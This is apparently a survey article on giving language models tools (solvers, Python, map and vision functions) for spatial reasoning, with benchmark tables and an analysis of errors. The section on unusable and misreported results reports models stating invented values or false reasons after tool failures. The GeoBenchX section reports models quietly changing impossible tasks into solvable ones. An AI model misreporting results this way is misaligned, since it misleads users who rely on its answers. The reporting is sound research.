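Open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, came close to GPT-5's accuracy when they only had to translate the problems into logic for a solver. Models with one to four billion parameters often wrote logic that the solver couldn't read, and small versions of R1 didn't follow the instruction to translate and tried to solve the problems in prose.

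### Python switched on and off

When a question doesn't fit a solver's rules, the model can write a Python program instead. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) tested three models on 285 geometry and planning problems, once with no tools and once with Python and web search. Software checked every answer and gave partial credit on some tasks. The table shows both sets of scores.

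| Task | Problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining points into triangles | 25 | 8% → 64% | 4% → 40% | 16% → 64% |
| Shadows of tetrahedra | 20 | 16% → 9% | 31% → 52% | 5% → 73% |
| Fitting pipes into a loop | 40 | 35% → 28% | 85% → 78% | 90% → 85% |
| Hyper-Snake, a planning game | 13 | 21% → 8% | 36% → 96% | 58% → 46% |
| Levelling terrain | 9 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
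| All tasks | 285 | 35% → 38% | 58% → 66% | 58% → 64% |

Tools raised overall accuracy by three to nine points, but the gains varied widely between tasks. In the triangle task, models must produce a Delaunay triangulation, in which no point lies inside the circle through the corners of any triangle. Working this out in text means testing a great many circles, but a standard Python library does it in one call. All three models gained at least 36 points on this task. They still missed some problems that the library function would have solved, so they must sometimes have failed to use it properly or given up.

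GPT-5.2 sometimes returned an empty answer or declined the task. With tools, the share of such replies among the failures that Vira and Harris classified fell from 68% to 44%.

All three models did slightly worse with tools on the pipe task. Vira and Harris saw similar drops on some of the easier tasks and suggest that handling tools can displace reasoning that would have worked. Chance could also explain small drops, since each model attempted each problem only once. Chance is less likely to explain Gemini's jump from 36% to 96% on Hyper-Snake, even with only 13 problems. GPT-5.2 and Claude both got worse at the same game with tools, so the benefit depends on the program a model writes.

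More reasoning was not a substitute for tools. On basic geometry and topology problems, GPT-5.2 without tools scored 4% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 76% with about 33,000, and 73% with twice that limit.

FloorplanQA shows more clearly which calculations Python helps with. Rodionov and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Python interpreter and repeated the questions about furnished rooms designed by people.

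| Question | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two objects | 56% | 99% |
| Angle from one object to another | 55% | 96% |
| Whether a new object fits | 65% | 95% |
| Which objects block a line of sight | 47% | 87% |
| How far an object can slide | 57% | 48% |
| A path that avoids every obstacle | 25% | 13% |
| Largest rectangle that fits in the free space | 7.5% | 3% |

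With Python, GPT-4.1 scored 99% on distances, compared with 78.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate model in the original tests. On the last three questions, GPT-4.1 did worse with Python than without it. Rodionov and colleagues conclude that tools fix errors in arithmetic but not in logic.

Their conclusion fits GPT-4.1, but it reflects the quality of that model's programs more than the limits of Python. Known algorithms can find a shortest path or a largest empty rectangle, so a model that writes the right program will get the right answer. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and a model that programs better might do much better, though that is a guess until someone repeats the test.

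### Questions about real places

Tools improve accuracy most on questions about real places, where they supply facts as well as calculation. *LimoBench* has 82 questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. They ask for things like the coordinates of a gym, the cycling distance between a church and a school, or every pair of a car repair shop and a pub at most 200 metres apart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered 3.1% correctly without tools and 99.3% with 12 map tools. The other models tested with the same tools scored between 92.2% and 100%.

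More reasoning effort barely helped GPT-6 Luna without tools, because a model can't deduce the location of a place if it never learned it. In a preliminary test, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash misplaced locations by hundreds of metres to several kilometres. They generally did worse in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York, which people write about more. Each model answered only ten questions of each type per city, so the pattern is only suggestive.

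The tools made GPT-6 Luna 0.2 seconds slower per question and 2.2 times as expensive. Two rival toolsets did well at looking up places and coordinates but worse at routes and at searches that return several places, especially when the model had to improvise a function that the toolset lacked.

The 99.3% accuracy measures agreement with OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, because the answer key and the tools use the same snapshot of it. If a pub closed last year but is still on the map, naming it counts as correct.

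Other benchmarks show smaller gains, partly because their tools return less tidy data. *Spatial-Agent* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model should organise its tool calls. Given the question "What is the driving time from my hotel to the nearest coffee shop?", its system first identifies the things mentioned and the part each plays in the calculation. It then uses templates, which are ready-made sequences for common kinds of question, to put the steps in order: locate the hotel, find coffee shops, pick the nearest, request a route and read off the time. Functions for geocoding, searching, distances, bearings and routes carry out the steps.

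Bao and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in several set-ups. In ReAct, a widely used method, the model alternates between writing a thought and calling a tool. Reflexion adds a review of failed attempts, and in Plan-and-Solve the model writes an overall plan first. The MapEval questions come from the part of the benchmark that requires map tools. The MapQA questions are about places in Southern California and Illinois.

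| Set-up, all with GPT-4o-mini | MapEval | MapQA |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 32% | 14% |
| ReAct | 33% | 44% |
| Reflexion | 38% | 54% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 41% | not reported |
| Spatial-Agent without templates | 39% | not reported |
| Spatial-Agent | 45% | 61% |

On MapQA, access to tools raised accuracy by 30 points, and better organisation added another 18. On MapEval, ReAct scored less than one point higher than the model without tools. It did better on facts about single places, the same on routes, and worse on nearby places and trips.

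Bao and colleagues report a 96% improvement on MapEval, but their baseline is a tool-using system that scored only 23%, lower than GPT-4o-mini without tools. Compared with the same model without tools, the gain is 13 points, or 40%. The templates account for about six of those points, and without them the system scores below Plan-and-Solve. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify the parts of a question and arrange the steps made a bigger difference than the templates, raising its score from 50% to 61%.

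With GPT-5, the system reached 72% on MapEval, the highest score in the study. Bao and colleagues didn't run GPT-5 without tools, so it is unclear how much of that score came from the system and how much from a better model. They examined 68 wrong answers and traced about four-fifths to incomplete data or mismatched search results from the map services.

### Which tools produce the gain?

*Geo-ReAct*, by Al Nazi, Shang and colleagues, compares different sets of tools and does not test a model without tools. Every system in the comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash and could query the same PostGIS database of OpenStreetMap data. The strongest competing system, RAISE, could inspect the database's tables, write a query and revise it after an error. Geo-ReAct could do the same and also had five spatial tools, which extract the conditions from a question, find a place's coordinates, fetch a region's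 boundary, find where the database stores a type of feature such as parks, and calculate distances, areas and counts.

| Benchmark and type of answer | RAISE | Geo-ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| GS-QA, names and places | 48% | 63% |
| GS-QA, numbers | 24% | 70% |
| MapQA, names and places | 46% | 52% |
| MapQA, numbers | 28% | 89% |

A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the right value. On GS-QA, a set of 2,800 questions about the United States, Geo-ReAct used less than half as many tokens as RAISE because it spent less time exploring the database.

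The gains on numerical questions are large because a query can run successfully and still return a wrong number. OpenStreetMap may store one park as a point and another as an outline. A point has zero area, so a query that adds up the areas of points returns zero without an error message. Geo-ReAct's tool for locating features picks the outlines when the question is about area.

RAISE's wrong distances on MapQA are another example of this problem. Its accuracy, and that of two other rivals, improved sharply when the tolerance rose from 10% to 20%. Al Nazi and colleagues suspect that the systems mixed up units or coordinate systems. Measuring on the flat projection that most web maps use could explain the errors, since it stretches distances by about 20% at the latitude of Southern California.

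Al Nazi and colleagues removed the system's five spatial tools one after another to see which mattered, testing it on a tenth of GS-QA. Accuracy on numbers fell from 70% to 28%. The largest drop, from 62% to 33%, came when they removed the tool that fetches boundaries, which is needed for questions such as "What is the total length of all streams in Walton County, Georgia?" Accuracy on names barely changed until the last two tools were removed, including the one that finds coordinates. Because the removals were cumulative, a different order might have divided the losses differently among the tools.

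### Tools for pictures

A photograph doesn't contain exact coordinates as a map database does. For questions about pictures, the tools are usually other neural networks that detect objects, trace their outlines or estimate how far away they are, and their measurements also contain errors.

In *LAST*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-reading model from Alibaba, to call tools of this kind and use the results. Its average score over several spatial tests rose from 55.4 to 73.6, but much of that gain may come from the training itself. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the training, they trained another copy on the same data with all the tool results removed.

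| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without tool results | Trained with tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 78% | 84% | 91% |
| SPBench-SI | 45% | 64% | 67% |
| EmbSpatial | 70% | 78% | 81% |
| MSMU | 14% | 40% | 41% |

On three of the four benchmarks, training without tool results produced at least three-quarters of the gain. The tool results added about eight points on CVBench and one to three points on the others. They added only 1.4 points on MSMU, where the questions are about actual sizes and distances and measuring tools might be expected to help most.

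Some models benefit from the same tools without being trained to use them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 67% to 85% on relations between objects and from 80% to 95% on distances in depth. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash also improved on relations, but its accuracy on distances fell from 73% to 65%. Tian and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's weaker multi-step reasoning.

Running Python code does little by itself to help a model answer questions about images. *SpatialClaw* (2026) reports that a model that could run code but had no tools for measuring the image scored 2.7 points higher than the same model with no tools. Without measuring tools, the code has no positions to calculate with.

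How a model gets the measurements also affects its accuracy. *SpaceMCP* (2026) compared a model that could request measurements one at a time with one that received a long list of them as text. The model given the list scored 10.1 points lower on one visual benchmark and 7.8 lower on another. A model that can make requests doesn't have to search the text for the right number. It can also combine functions, for example by finding which way a person faces and then the bearing of a chair relative to that direction, a result the list didn't contain.

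The advantage of tools may shrink as models improve. *S-Agent 2.0* (2026) reports that the gain from SpatialClaw's tools falls as the underlying model gets larger, much faster than the gain from S-Agent's own tools does. S-Agent competes with SpatialClaw, so the reported difference between the two deserves some caution. The decline is plausible, though, because Wang and colleagues found that solvers no longer helped the strongest models on short logic problems.

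## What still goes wrong when a tool does the calculation?

Most errors happen when the model decides whether to call a tool, writes the inputs or reports the result. The tool's arithmetic is rarely the problem. Suppose a tourist asks how many bakeries there are within 500 metres of the Louvre in Paris, and the right answer is 14. The table shows that question at each step of the loop.

| Point in the loop | Error | What comes back |
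|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call | The model makes no call | A guess from memory, such as "about ten" |
| Choosing a tool | The model calls a function that finds the nearest place | One bakery |
| Matching the name | The geocoder picks the Louvre Abu Dhabi | A correct count for the wrong museum |
| Writing the coordinates | The model swaps latitude and longitude | No bakeries, because the point is in the Indian Ocean |
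| Giving the distance | The software reads 500 as degrees instead of metres | Every bakery on Earth |
| Formatting the inputs | The model writes "500 m" where the function requires a number | An error message |
| Searching the data | The database still lists two bakeries that have closed | 16 |
| Reporting the result | The function returns 14, but the model copies another number | A wrong count |

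Only the formatting error produces an error message. The user might notice a count that covers the whole planet, but the other answers look normal.

### Missing calls and wrong tools

Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark*, tested nine models with access to 16 tools on 93 environmental tasks about Spain and Portugal. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 61%. Missing tool calls made up 68% of the errors in the failed runs, while extracting the wrong data made up 10%. A run could also fail for an unnecessary call or a missing keyword, so some of these failures wouldn't matter to a user.

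*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. Missed functions made up 57% to 63% of its errors and wrong inputs 22% to 25%. Its success rate fell from 100% with one tool to between 32% and 70% with ten, depending on the prompting method. In *EVGeoQA* (2026), a test that involves finding charging stations for electric cars, agents often stopped exploring too early.

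A developer can require the model to call a tool, but the model may still make the wrong call or too few calls. Another remedy is to combine several steps in one function. When Diaz-Ireland and colleagues asked whether Murcia or Córdoba was better suited to storing carbon dioxide underground, the model needed only one call to a comparison function, which returned 68.5% and 68.4%. With a function that handled one province at a time, the model could have looked up only one of them. But the developer has to foresee each combination, and every added function gives the model one more to choose from.

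### Wrong places, swapped coordinates and wrong units

The name people use for a place may not be the one in the database. Students at Purdue University call one building PMU, for Purdue Memorial Union, but OpenStreetMap lists it as Purdue Student Union. *LimoBench* includes 12 questions with nicknames or vague phrases because a plain text search can't resolve them.

The main remedy is for the tool to return the full name and region of the place it matched, and for the app to show them. Someone asking about Paris would notice a match to "Louvre Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates". This works less well when the user doesn't know the area, and hardly at all when an answer depends on dozens of matched names, because few users will read them all.

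Swapped coordinates are easy to catch for Los Angeles, because −118 is not a possible latitude. They are harder to catch for the Louvre, at about 48.86 north and 2.34 east, because both numbers are possible latitudes. The same is true of everywhere between 90 degrees west and 90 degrees east, which includes Europe, Africa and the eastern United States.

One *LimoBench* question combines two of these faults. A friend's phone shows "86.91365, 40.43011", and she is somewhere in West Lafayette, Indiana. Read with latitude first, the numbers give a point in the Arctic Ocean about 340 km from the North Pole. Swapping them gives a point in western China, because the phone also left out the longitude's minus sign. The model can work this out only because the question names the city. Code can similarly reject any point outside the expected city or country, but an app that covers the whole world has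 no such boundary.

Developers can put the unit in the name of the input, such as "radius_m" instead of "radius", but the model still has to convert the value. If the user asks for bakeries within 2 km and the model enters 2, the function searches within two metres of the starting point and correctly finds none. The model may then report that the area has no bakeries.

Field names also can't fix a mismatch between two datasets, such as when one stores positions in degrees and the other in metres on a flat projection. Experts tagged 244 of the 349 tasks in *GISAgentBench* as having a risk of mismatched coordinate systems. The six models it tested solved 22% of those tasks on average, compared with about 28% of the rest.

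### Malformed inputs

Better models don't always write better-formed tool calls. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) investigated failures in Pi, a coding agent whose file-editing tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Unlike older Claude models, the newer Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". In the calls that Ronacher inspected, the replacement text was exactly right, but Pi rejected them because of the extra fields.

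Ronacher couldn't reproduce the failure with a short, fresh request, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate. Strict mode, which blocks any token that doesn't fit the schema, eliminated the failures in his runs.

Ronacher's explanation is that Anthropic trained these models with software like its own coding agent, Claude Code, which silently drops unknown fields and repairs other mistakes, so a stray field would go unpenalized during training. This is plausible but hard to check, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training set-up. He found the invented fields at the end of long texts inside a list, so a distance function that takes four plain numbers may be less prone to this error than a tool that takes a list of places with long descriptions.

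Smaller models make cruder mistakes. *Mission Impossible*, a developer's blog post from March 2026, describes a weather function that took no inputs because it always reported conditions at the developer's home. Small models running locally sometimes called it with made-up coordinates, "usually Shanghai".

Strict mode is the best fix for malformed inputs, but Anthropic limits how complex the tool definitions can be, and a correctly formatted call can still contain the wrong city. The alternative is to check the call, return an error and let the model try again. If a model fails 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of failing three times in a row. But attempts in the same conversation may not be independent, because something in that conversation may have caused the failure.

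In *GeoAgentBench*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that feedback helps. They gave seven models 117 mapping tools and measured how often the final call at each step used the right tool with the right inputs. The best model scored 43% when it called tools directly and 54% when it wrote out a thought after each result. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 44%, but GPT-4o mini fell from 35% to 33%. When models had to write a full plan first and couldn't revise it, their finished maps scored less than 4 out of 100, compared with up to 78 for models that could react to results.

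### How translation errors compound

When the tool is a symbolic solver, translation errors add up over a long text much as wrong steps do over a long route. If the model translates each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it translates all n statements correctly with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, this probability is about 90% for 10 statements and 37% for 100. To get 100 statements right 90% of the time, p must be about 0.999.

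McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DecompSR*. Their program generates a random walk on a grid that never visits a square twice, describes each step in a sentence, and adds a question about the direction from one object to another. The model translated the whole description into facts, and an ASP solver combined them. The table shows accuracy, rounded in the paper to the nearest 10%, by the number of steps in the walk.

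| Translator | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| A program that knows the sentence templates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Formula with p = 0.993 | 99% | 93% | 87% | 70% | 50% |

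The last program row shows that the solver's rules were correct, so every lost point was a translation error. The formula fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well. It fits GPT-5.1 only if the model also fails about 10% of stories regardless of length, perhaps because of a step it does once per story, such as translating the question. GPT-4o did worse on the longest stories than its results on shorter ones would predict, so its errors there were probably not independent. These fits are rough because half of the stories also contained irrelevant sentences.

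The solver still made both models much more accurate on shorter stories. When they worked in text with five solved examples, GPT-4o got 21% of ten-step stories right and o4-mini got 52%. With the solver, both got about 90% right.

Some translation errors are easy to detect. If the model leaves out the full stop at the end of a fact, the solver won't run. Each story has exactly one answer, so if the solver returns two answers or none, a program can detect the mistake and send the story back. But if the model reverses a relation, the solver may return a single wrong direction with no sign of an error. Smaller models mostly made syntax errors, while larger ones mostly got the meaning wrong. A stronger translator therefore makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are the kind a solver may not reveal.

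Redundant facts would make errors easier to detect. For example, if a story also stated where the last object was relative to the first, a reversed fact would usually contradict that statement. McPheat and colleagues' stories have no such redundancy, except that some include distracting sentences. Translating one sentence per request might also reduce errors, but they had the models translate each story in a single request, and 100 requests would be slower.

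### Unusable, wrong and misreported results

A well-formed call can still return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with made-up company systems for things like bank balances, flights and weather. Every call returned an unusable result, and the model had no other way to find the answer.

When a tool's result had an error status, Gemini 2.5 Flash never misled the user. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing, damaged or out of date, it often did, either by stating a value anyway or by giving a false reason for not answering. It misled the user for 45% of results with a blacked-out value and 19% of outdated ones. Across all eight kinds of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

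Adding one sentence that required the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had failed cut the rate to 0.9%. The developer's program can also read that line and withhold the answer if the retrieval failed. Outdated records in a map database are harder to catch, because a bakery that closed last month still comes back with a normal name and address. If the record included the date someone last checked it, the model could at least report that date.

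Models also tend to accept wrong results that look plausible. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the results that 14 models received from web search, another language model and code execution. The models adopted the false web results 68% of the time on average, and more than a third of the false results from each of the other tools. They often gave wrong answers to questions they would have answered correctly without the tool, and some wrote the right answer in their reasoning before adopting the wrong one. Prompts that told them to verify results reduced the problem without much loss of accuracy when the results were right.

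Map tools are particularly weak at searching for nearby places. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the version with GPT-5 correctly answered 86% of questions about single places but only 53% of questions about nearby places.

Finally, the model can have the right result and still answer incorrectly. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that ran a chemistry simulator, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Some agents received the full report, while others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but those with the table of contents included it in their answers less often. In *EVGeoQA*, agents mixed up the details of different places when the tool results were long. In *Mission Impossible*, a small model received the weather data but replied with placeholders such as "[Temperature]".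 It gave the actual figures when the developer asked again.

Developers can reduce these errors by having tools return only the values the question needs. The tools in *LimoBench* refer to a building by a short identifier instead of copying its whole outline into the conversation. This helps less when the user asks for a long answer, such as a list of 40 shops with their opening hours.

### Long chains of calls

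*GISAgentBench*, the newest large test of mapping work, shows how these errors accumulate. Its 349 tasks come from questions that professionals posted on a forum, with the locations changed so that models couldn't reuse the published answers. One task is to draw a 400-metre zone around every census tract in New York and calculate what percentage of each zone is parkland. The agents could make up to 50 tool calls, and their output file had to match a reference within a small tolerance.

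| Model | Tasks solved | Calls that returned an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 12.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.3% | 9.5% |

The four strongest models rarely triggered an error message, yet they failed at least two-thirds of the tasks. The reference solutions average 11.7 tool calls. If each call had a 91% chance of being right, a chain of that length would be right 33% of the time, which is about the best score any model got in the test.

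Of the failed runs, 28% left out a necessary step, 18% did steps in the wrong order and 13% used the wrong tool. Only 8% had a wrong input or formula. A typical ordering error was changing the resolution of an elevation map after calculating slopes from it instead of before. Another 14% of the failed runs contained every required step in a valid order but still produced the wrong output, with no visible cause.

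The low scores overstate the problem somewhat. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66% on a measure that gives credit for partly correct output, and every model failed some tasks in the same way, which may mean those tasks are flawed. Claude Fable 5 produced the reference solutions, which three experts checked. Each model attempted each task only once, in July 2026, and the test doesn't cover the strongest models released since. But a model has difficulty correcting errors that return no message, however many attempts it has.

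### Questions that a system should refuse

Some tasks are impossible with the tools provided, and a good system should report that. About half of the tasks in *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) are impossible. The agent had 23 functions that load, filter, combine and map data, another for rejecting a task, and up to 25 rounds of calls. Fewer rounds were not enough for some tasks, and more didn't help.

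The 202 tasks fall into four groups. The simplest tasks join statistics to a map, for example to show income against electricity use. The second group requires some processing first, such as selecting the countries of Western Asia. The third requires spatial operations ("How many people live within 1 km from a railway in Bangladesh?"), and the fourth involves heatmaps or contour lines. The table shows how often each model's steps matched an accepted solution. Its figures come from the first version of the paper, which covers seven models, while a later version covers eight.

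| Model or rule | Solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Join and map | Process, then map | Spatial operations | Heatmaps and contours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53% | 37% | 72% | 60% | 40% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50% | 14% | 66% | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% | 63% | 65% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 43% | 20% | 54% | 33% | 33% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43% | 46% | 68% | 53% | 30% | 32% |
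| o3-mini | 21% | 76% | 36% | 46% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% | 53% |
| Rejecting every task | 0% | 100% | 17% | 50% | 43% | 76% |

The models that solved the most tasks were generally worse at rejecting impossible ones. The scores for the four groups are misleading because they mix the two abilities. In the group with heatmaps, 41 of 54 tasks were impossible, so o3-mini came first largely because it rejected so many tasks. A program that rejected every task would have beaten all seven models in that group. It would also have scored 49% on the whole test, where only GPT-4o did better, at about 51%.

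Krechetova and Kochedykov found seven common causes of error:

- Models misunderstood shapes, for example by using an area's central point in place of the whole area. The central point of a crescent-shaped lake can be on dry land.
- They relied on outdated knowledge, such as the members of the BRICS group of countries before it expanded in 2024.
- They filtered the data by their own spelling of a name, although they had a tool that listed the spellings in the dataset.
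- They combined datasets inefficiently, such as joining every county in the United States before selecting one state.
- They skipped a geographic filter and kept data for a whole continent when the task was about one country.
- They answered with data that covered only part of the area.
- They changed an impossible task into one that they could solve.

The last two are the most likely to mislead, because the user gets a finished map that answers a different question. The scores measure plans more than answers, because the three language models that did the scoring compared each agent's steps with the reference solutions and did not check the final numbers. They agreed with a human marker on 82% to 91% of a 44-task sample.

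Access to live tools doesn't reliably make a model better at recognising questions it can't answer. *Trust Before Autonomy* reports results for agents that used map tools on the 300 text questions in MapEval, 20 of which were unanswerable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 11 of those 20, up from eight when it was given the text. GPT-4o recognised three, down from eight.

These models are all old, and newer ones may be better at judging when to refuse. A developer can check by including impossible questions in the tests, such as one about a town missing from the database. The tests need ordinary questions too, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of impossible ones.

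## What does reliance on tools cost in generality?

A fixed function answers only the questions its author foresaw, using the conventions its author chose. A function that returns the distance between two points can't determine whether a ridge blocks a hiker's view of a lake. A language model will produce an answer, though it may be wrong. Moving the calculation into tools therefore tends to make a system more accurate on a narrower range of questions. Fine-tuning has a similar drawback, since the small models that learned to answer the lake and island questions gained almost nothing on StepGame.

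Relying on tools narrows the range of questions a model can answer reliably, but users can easily overlook this because the chat window still accepts any question. When no tool fits, the model may answer from memory or change the question into one that a tool can handle, and either answer looks the same as one calculated for the original question.

### What "west of" and "near" mean to a function

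"Is Los Angeles west of Nevada?" seems to have one answer, but three reasonable functions disagree about it.

| What the developer took "west of" to mean | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Further west than the state's centre | Yes | Los Angeles is at about 118 degrees west, the centre at about 117 |
| In the western sector of an eight-point compass, seen from the centre | No | Los Angeles lies to the south |
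| Beyond the state's western edge | No | Nevada reaches 120 degrees west |

Each rule suits some purpose. Longitude matters for the time of sunset, a compass sector helps with giving directions, and the state's edge helps with finding land outside the state. Many people would answer yes because California is west of Nevada. A developer could offer all these rules as separate functions, but then the model has to choose one, and its choice may change with the wording of the question.

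"Near" has no single threshold. A bakery 2 km away isn't near for someone on foot, while an airport 20 km away may count as near a city. Nearness also isn't transitive. If ten shops stand in a line, 300 m apart, each is near the next, but the first and last are 2.7 km apart.

If a developer fixes the search radius at 500 m, the app may tell someone in a village that there is no bakery nearby. If the model picks the radius, it can choose a larger one for a village, but it may also pick 500 m on one run and 1 km on another, so the app loses some of the repeatability that the tool was meant to provide. Stating the radius in the answer at least lets the user correct it.

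The same choice arises with frames of reference in systems that answer questions about images. *Geometrically Constrained Agent* (2026) offers three kinds of frame, based on an object, the camera or a direction. These cover most questions about still scenes in existing benchmarks, but not questions in which the frame itself moves, such as what is to the left of a car as it turns a corner.

### The same solver on regular and less regular text

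*Dspy-based Neural-Symbolic Pipeline to Enhance Spatial Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Sun and Kuhn, 2024) measures the trade-off most clearly, by testing one design on two benchmarks. A model turned each text into facts and rules for an ASP solver, and could repair the program several times if the solver reported an error.

SparQA is less regular than StepGame. It describes three blocks, each containing about four objects of various sizes, colours and shapes. Its text is about 2.5 times as long, and its relations include touching, near and far. About a third of its questions depend on words such as "all" and "only".

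| Model | StepGame, no solver | StepGame, solver | SparQA, no solver | SparQA, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31% | 88% | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 81% | 56% | 70% |

Wang, Sun and Kuhn report averages of 82% on StepGame and 69% on SparQA with the solver. They report gains of 40 to 50 points on StepGame, though their table implies slightly more, and 8 to 15 points on SparQA. Their conclusion gives different averages, 92% and 65%, without explaining the difference.

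SparQA left less room for improvement, because the models already got more than half of its questions right without help. But that explains only part of the difference, since the solver removed nearly three-quarters of the errors on StepGame and only a little over a quarter on SparQA.

The solver helped on SparQA only because the models could repair their programs. On the first attempt, accuracy was between 24% and 42%, lower than the models achieved without the solver. Many of the programs didn't run. After two rounds of feedback, accuracy reached about 70%.

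Wang, Sun and Kuhn also tried a simpler method, in which the model wrote down the facts and applied the rules itself in plain language. On StepGame, this scored 29 to 43 points below the logic solver. The gap was smaller on SparQA, where the text is less regular. There, the method came within one point of the solver for DeepSeek and 12 points for GPT-4o mini.

### Rules that someone has to write

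A common objection to such systems is that a person has to write the rules and the rules miss cases, and research from 2024 supports it. A template-matching program combined with a solver makes no errors on StepGame, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone must update the templates whenever a story uses a new one. Wang, Sun and Kuhn wrote the rules for SparQA by hand, such as the rule that if A is left of B, then B is right of A. In 28% of the errors they analysed, the program ran but found no answer because the facts and rules weren't enough to settle the question.

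A rule can also give an odd result in a case its author didn't consider. For the question "What block has all the black objects inside of it?", the paper's sample rule accepts a block if no other block contains a black object. If the scene has no black objects at all, the rule accepts every block.

Everyday language also depends on background knowledge that is hard to write down. *Neuro-symbolic Training for Reasoning over Spatial Language* (2024) compared LLMs with models fine-tuned using logical rules. The fine-tuned models did better on multi-step questions, including all those in StepGame, but the LLMs benefited from common sense on more realistic questions. Someone who reads that a cup is on a table in the kitchen knows that the cup is in the kitchen, but a solver needs a rule for that.

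### When does the language model still add anything?

*What Building a Minesweeper AI Taught Us About LLM Limitations*, an undated blog post, describes a system in which ordinary code ended up doing all the reasoning. In Minesweeper, each revealed number is the number of mines in the neighbouring cells, and the player must work out which hidden cells are safe. The developer showed the board to locally run language models, some with more than 30 billion parameters, and asked for a move.

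The models kept choosing cells that were already revealed. When the developer listed the valid moves as (0,4), (0,5) and (1,4), a model answered (3,0). Given a hint that cell (2,3) showed a 1 and that one of two neighbouring cells held a mine, the model chose (2,3). Models also flagged uncertain cells when guaranteed safe ones were available.

The system worked after five major revisions. By then, JavaScript code found and labelled the safe cells and the mines, and the model only had to pick a cell marked "SAFE" or flag one marked "MINES". The developer's separate solver, which uses no language model, wins every board that can be solved by logic.

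Replacing a model with the simplest program that could do its job can show what the model contributes. In Minesweeper, a few lines of code that pick the first safe cell would do at least as well, because the board is already structured data. Template matching had the same advantage on StepGame, whose sentences follow regular patterns. The model is useful when nobody can list the possible inputs in advance. For example, no short program can handle every way of asking for directions, or work out that students who write "PMU" mean a building listed under another name.

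The post doesn't name the models it tested, and the failures it reports may not apply to the best current ones. GPT-5.4, for example, answered 99% of a harder set of questions about a moving board without tools. The post also reports that Claude Code wrote the whole Minesweeper application on the first try from the developer's complete specification, so a language model that is unreliable at choosing moves can still write the program that chooses them.

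### A solver without hand-written rules

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (April 2026), Ishay and Lee, two of the three researchers behind the 2023 StepGame solver, tried to do without hand-written rules. They gave models only a short guide to the ASP language, with no worked examples or task-specific rules. The model writes a complete program, an ASP solver runs it, and the model reads the output and either accepts the answer or rewrites the program.

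Across 1,000 problems, including logic grids, unusual Sudoku variants and planning puzzles, the solver raised the average accuracy of five models from 51.3% to 78.0%. Without the chance to revise, the models scored 54.6%, so most of the gain came from correcting mistakes. The largest gains were on the hardest puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from solving none of the 12×12 logic grids to solving all of them.

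This is a good reply to the complaint about hand-written rules, but it hasn't been tested on spatial language. Logic grids and Sudoku come with their rules, but a question about a lake doesn't include the rule that the lake lies inside its shore, so the model would have to supply it. Ishay and Lee leave open whether the method works on ambiguous or open-ended problems. On one test, where the text specifies which rule takes priority, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.4%.

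The method also relies on the model to check its own program. Of the answers each model accepted, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3. Feedback removed almost all syntax errors from the reasoning models' programs, but in about half of the remaining failures on the logic grids and Sudoku, the program ran and returned a wrong answer.

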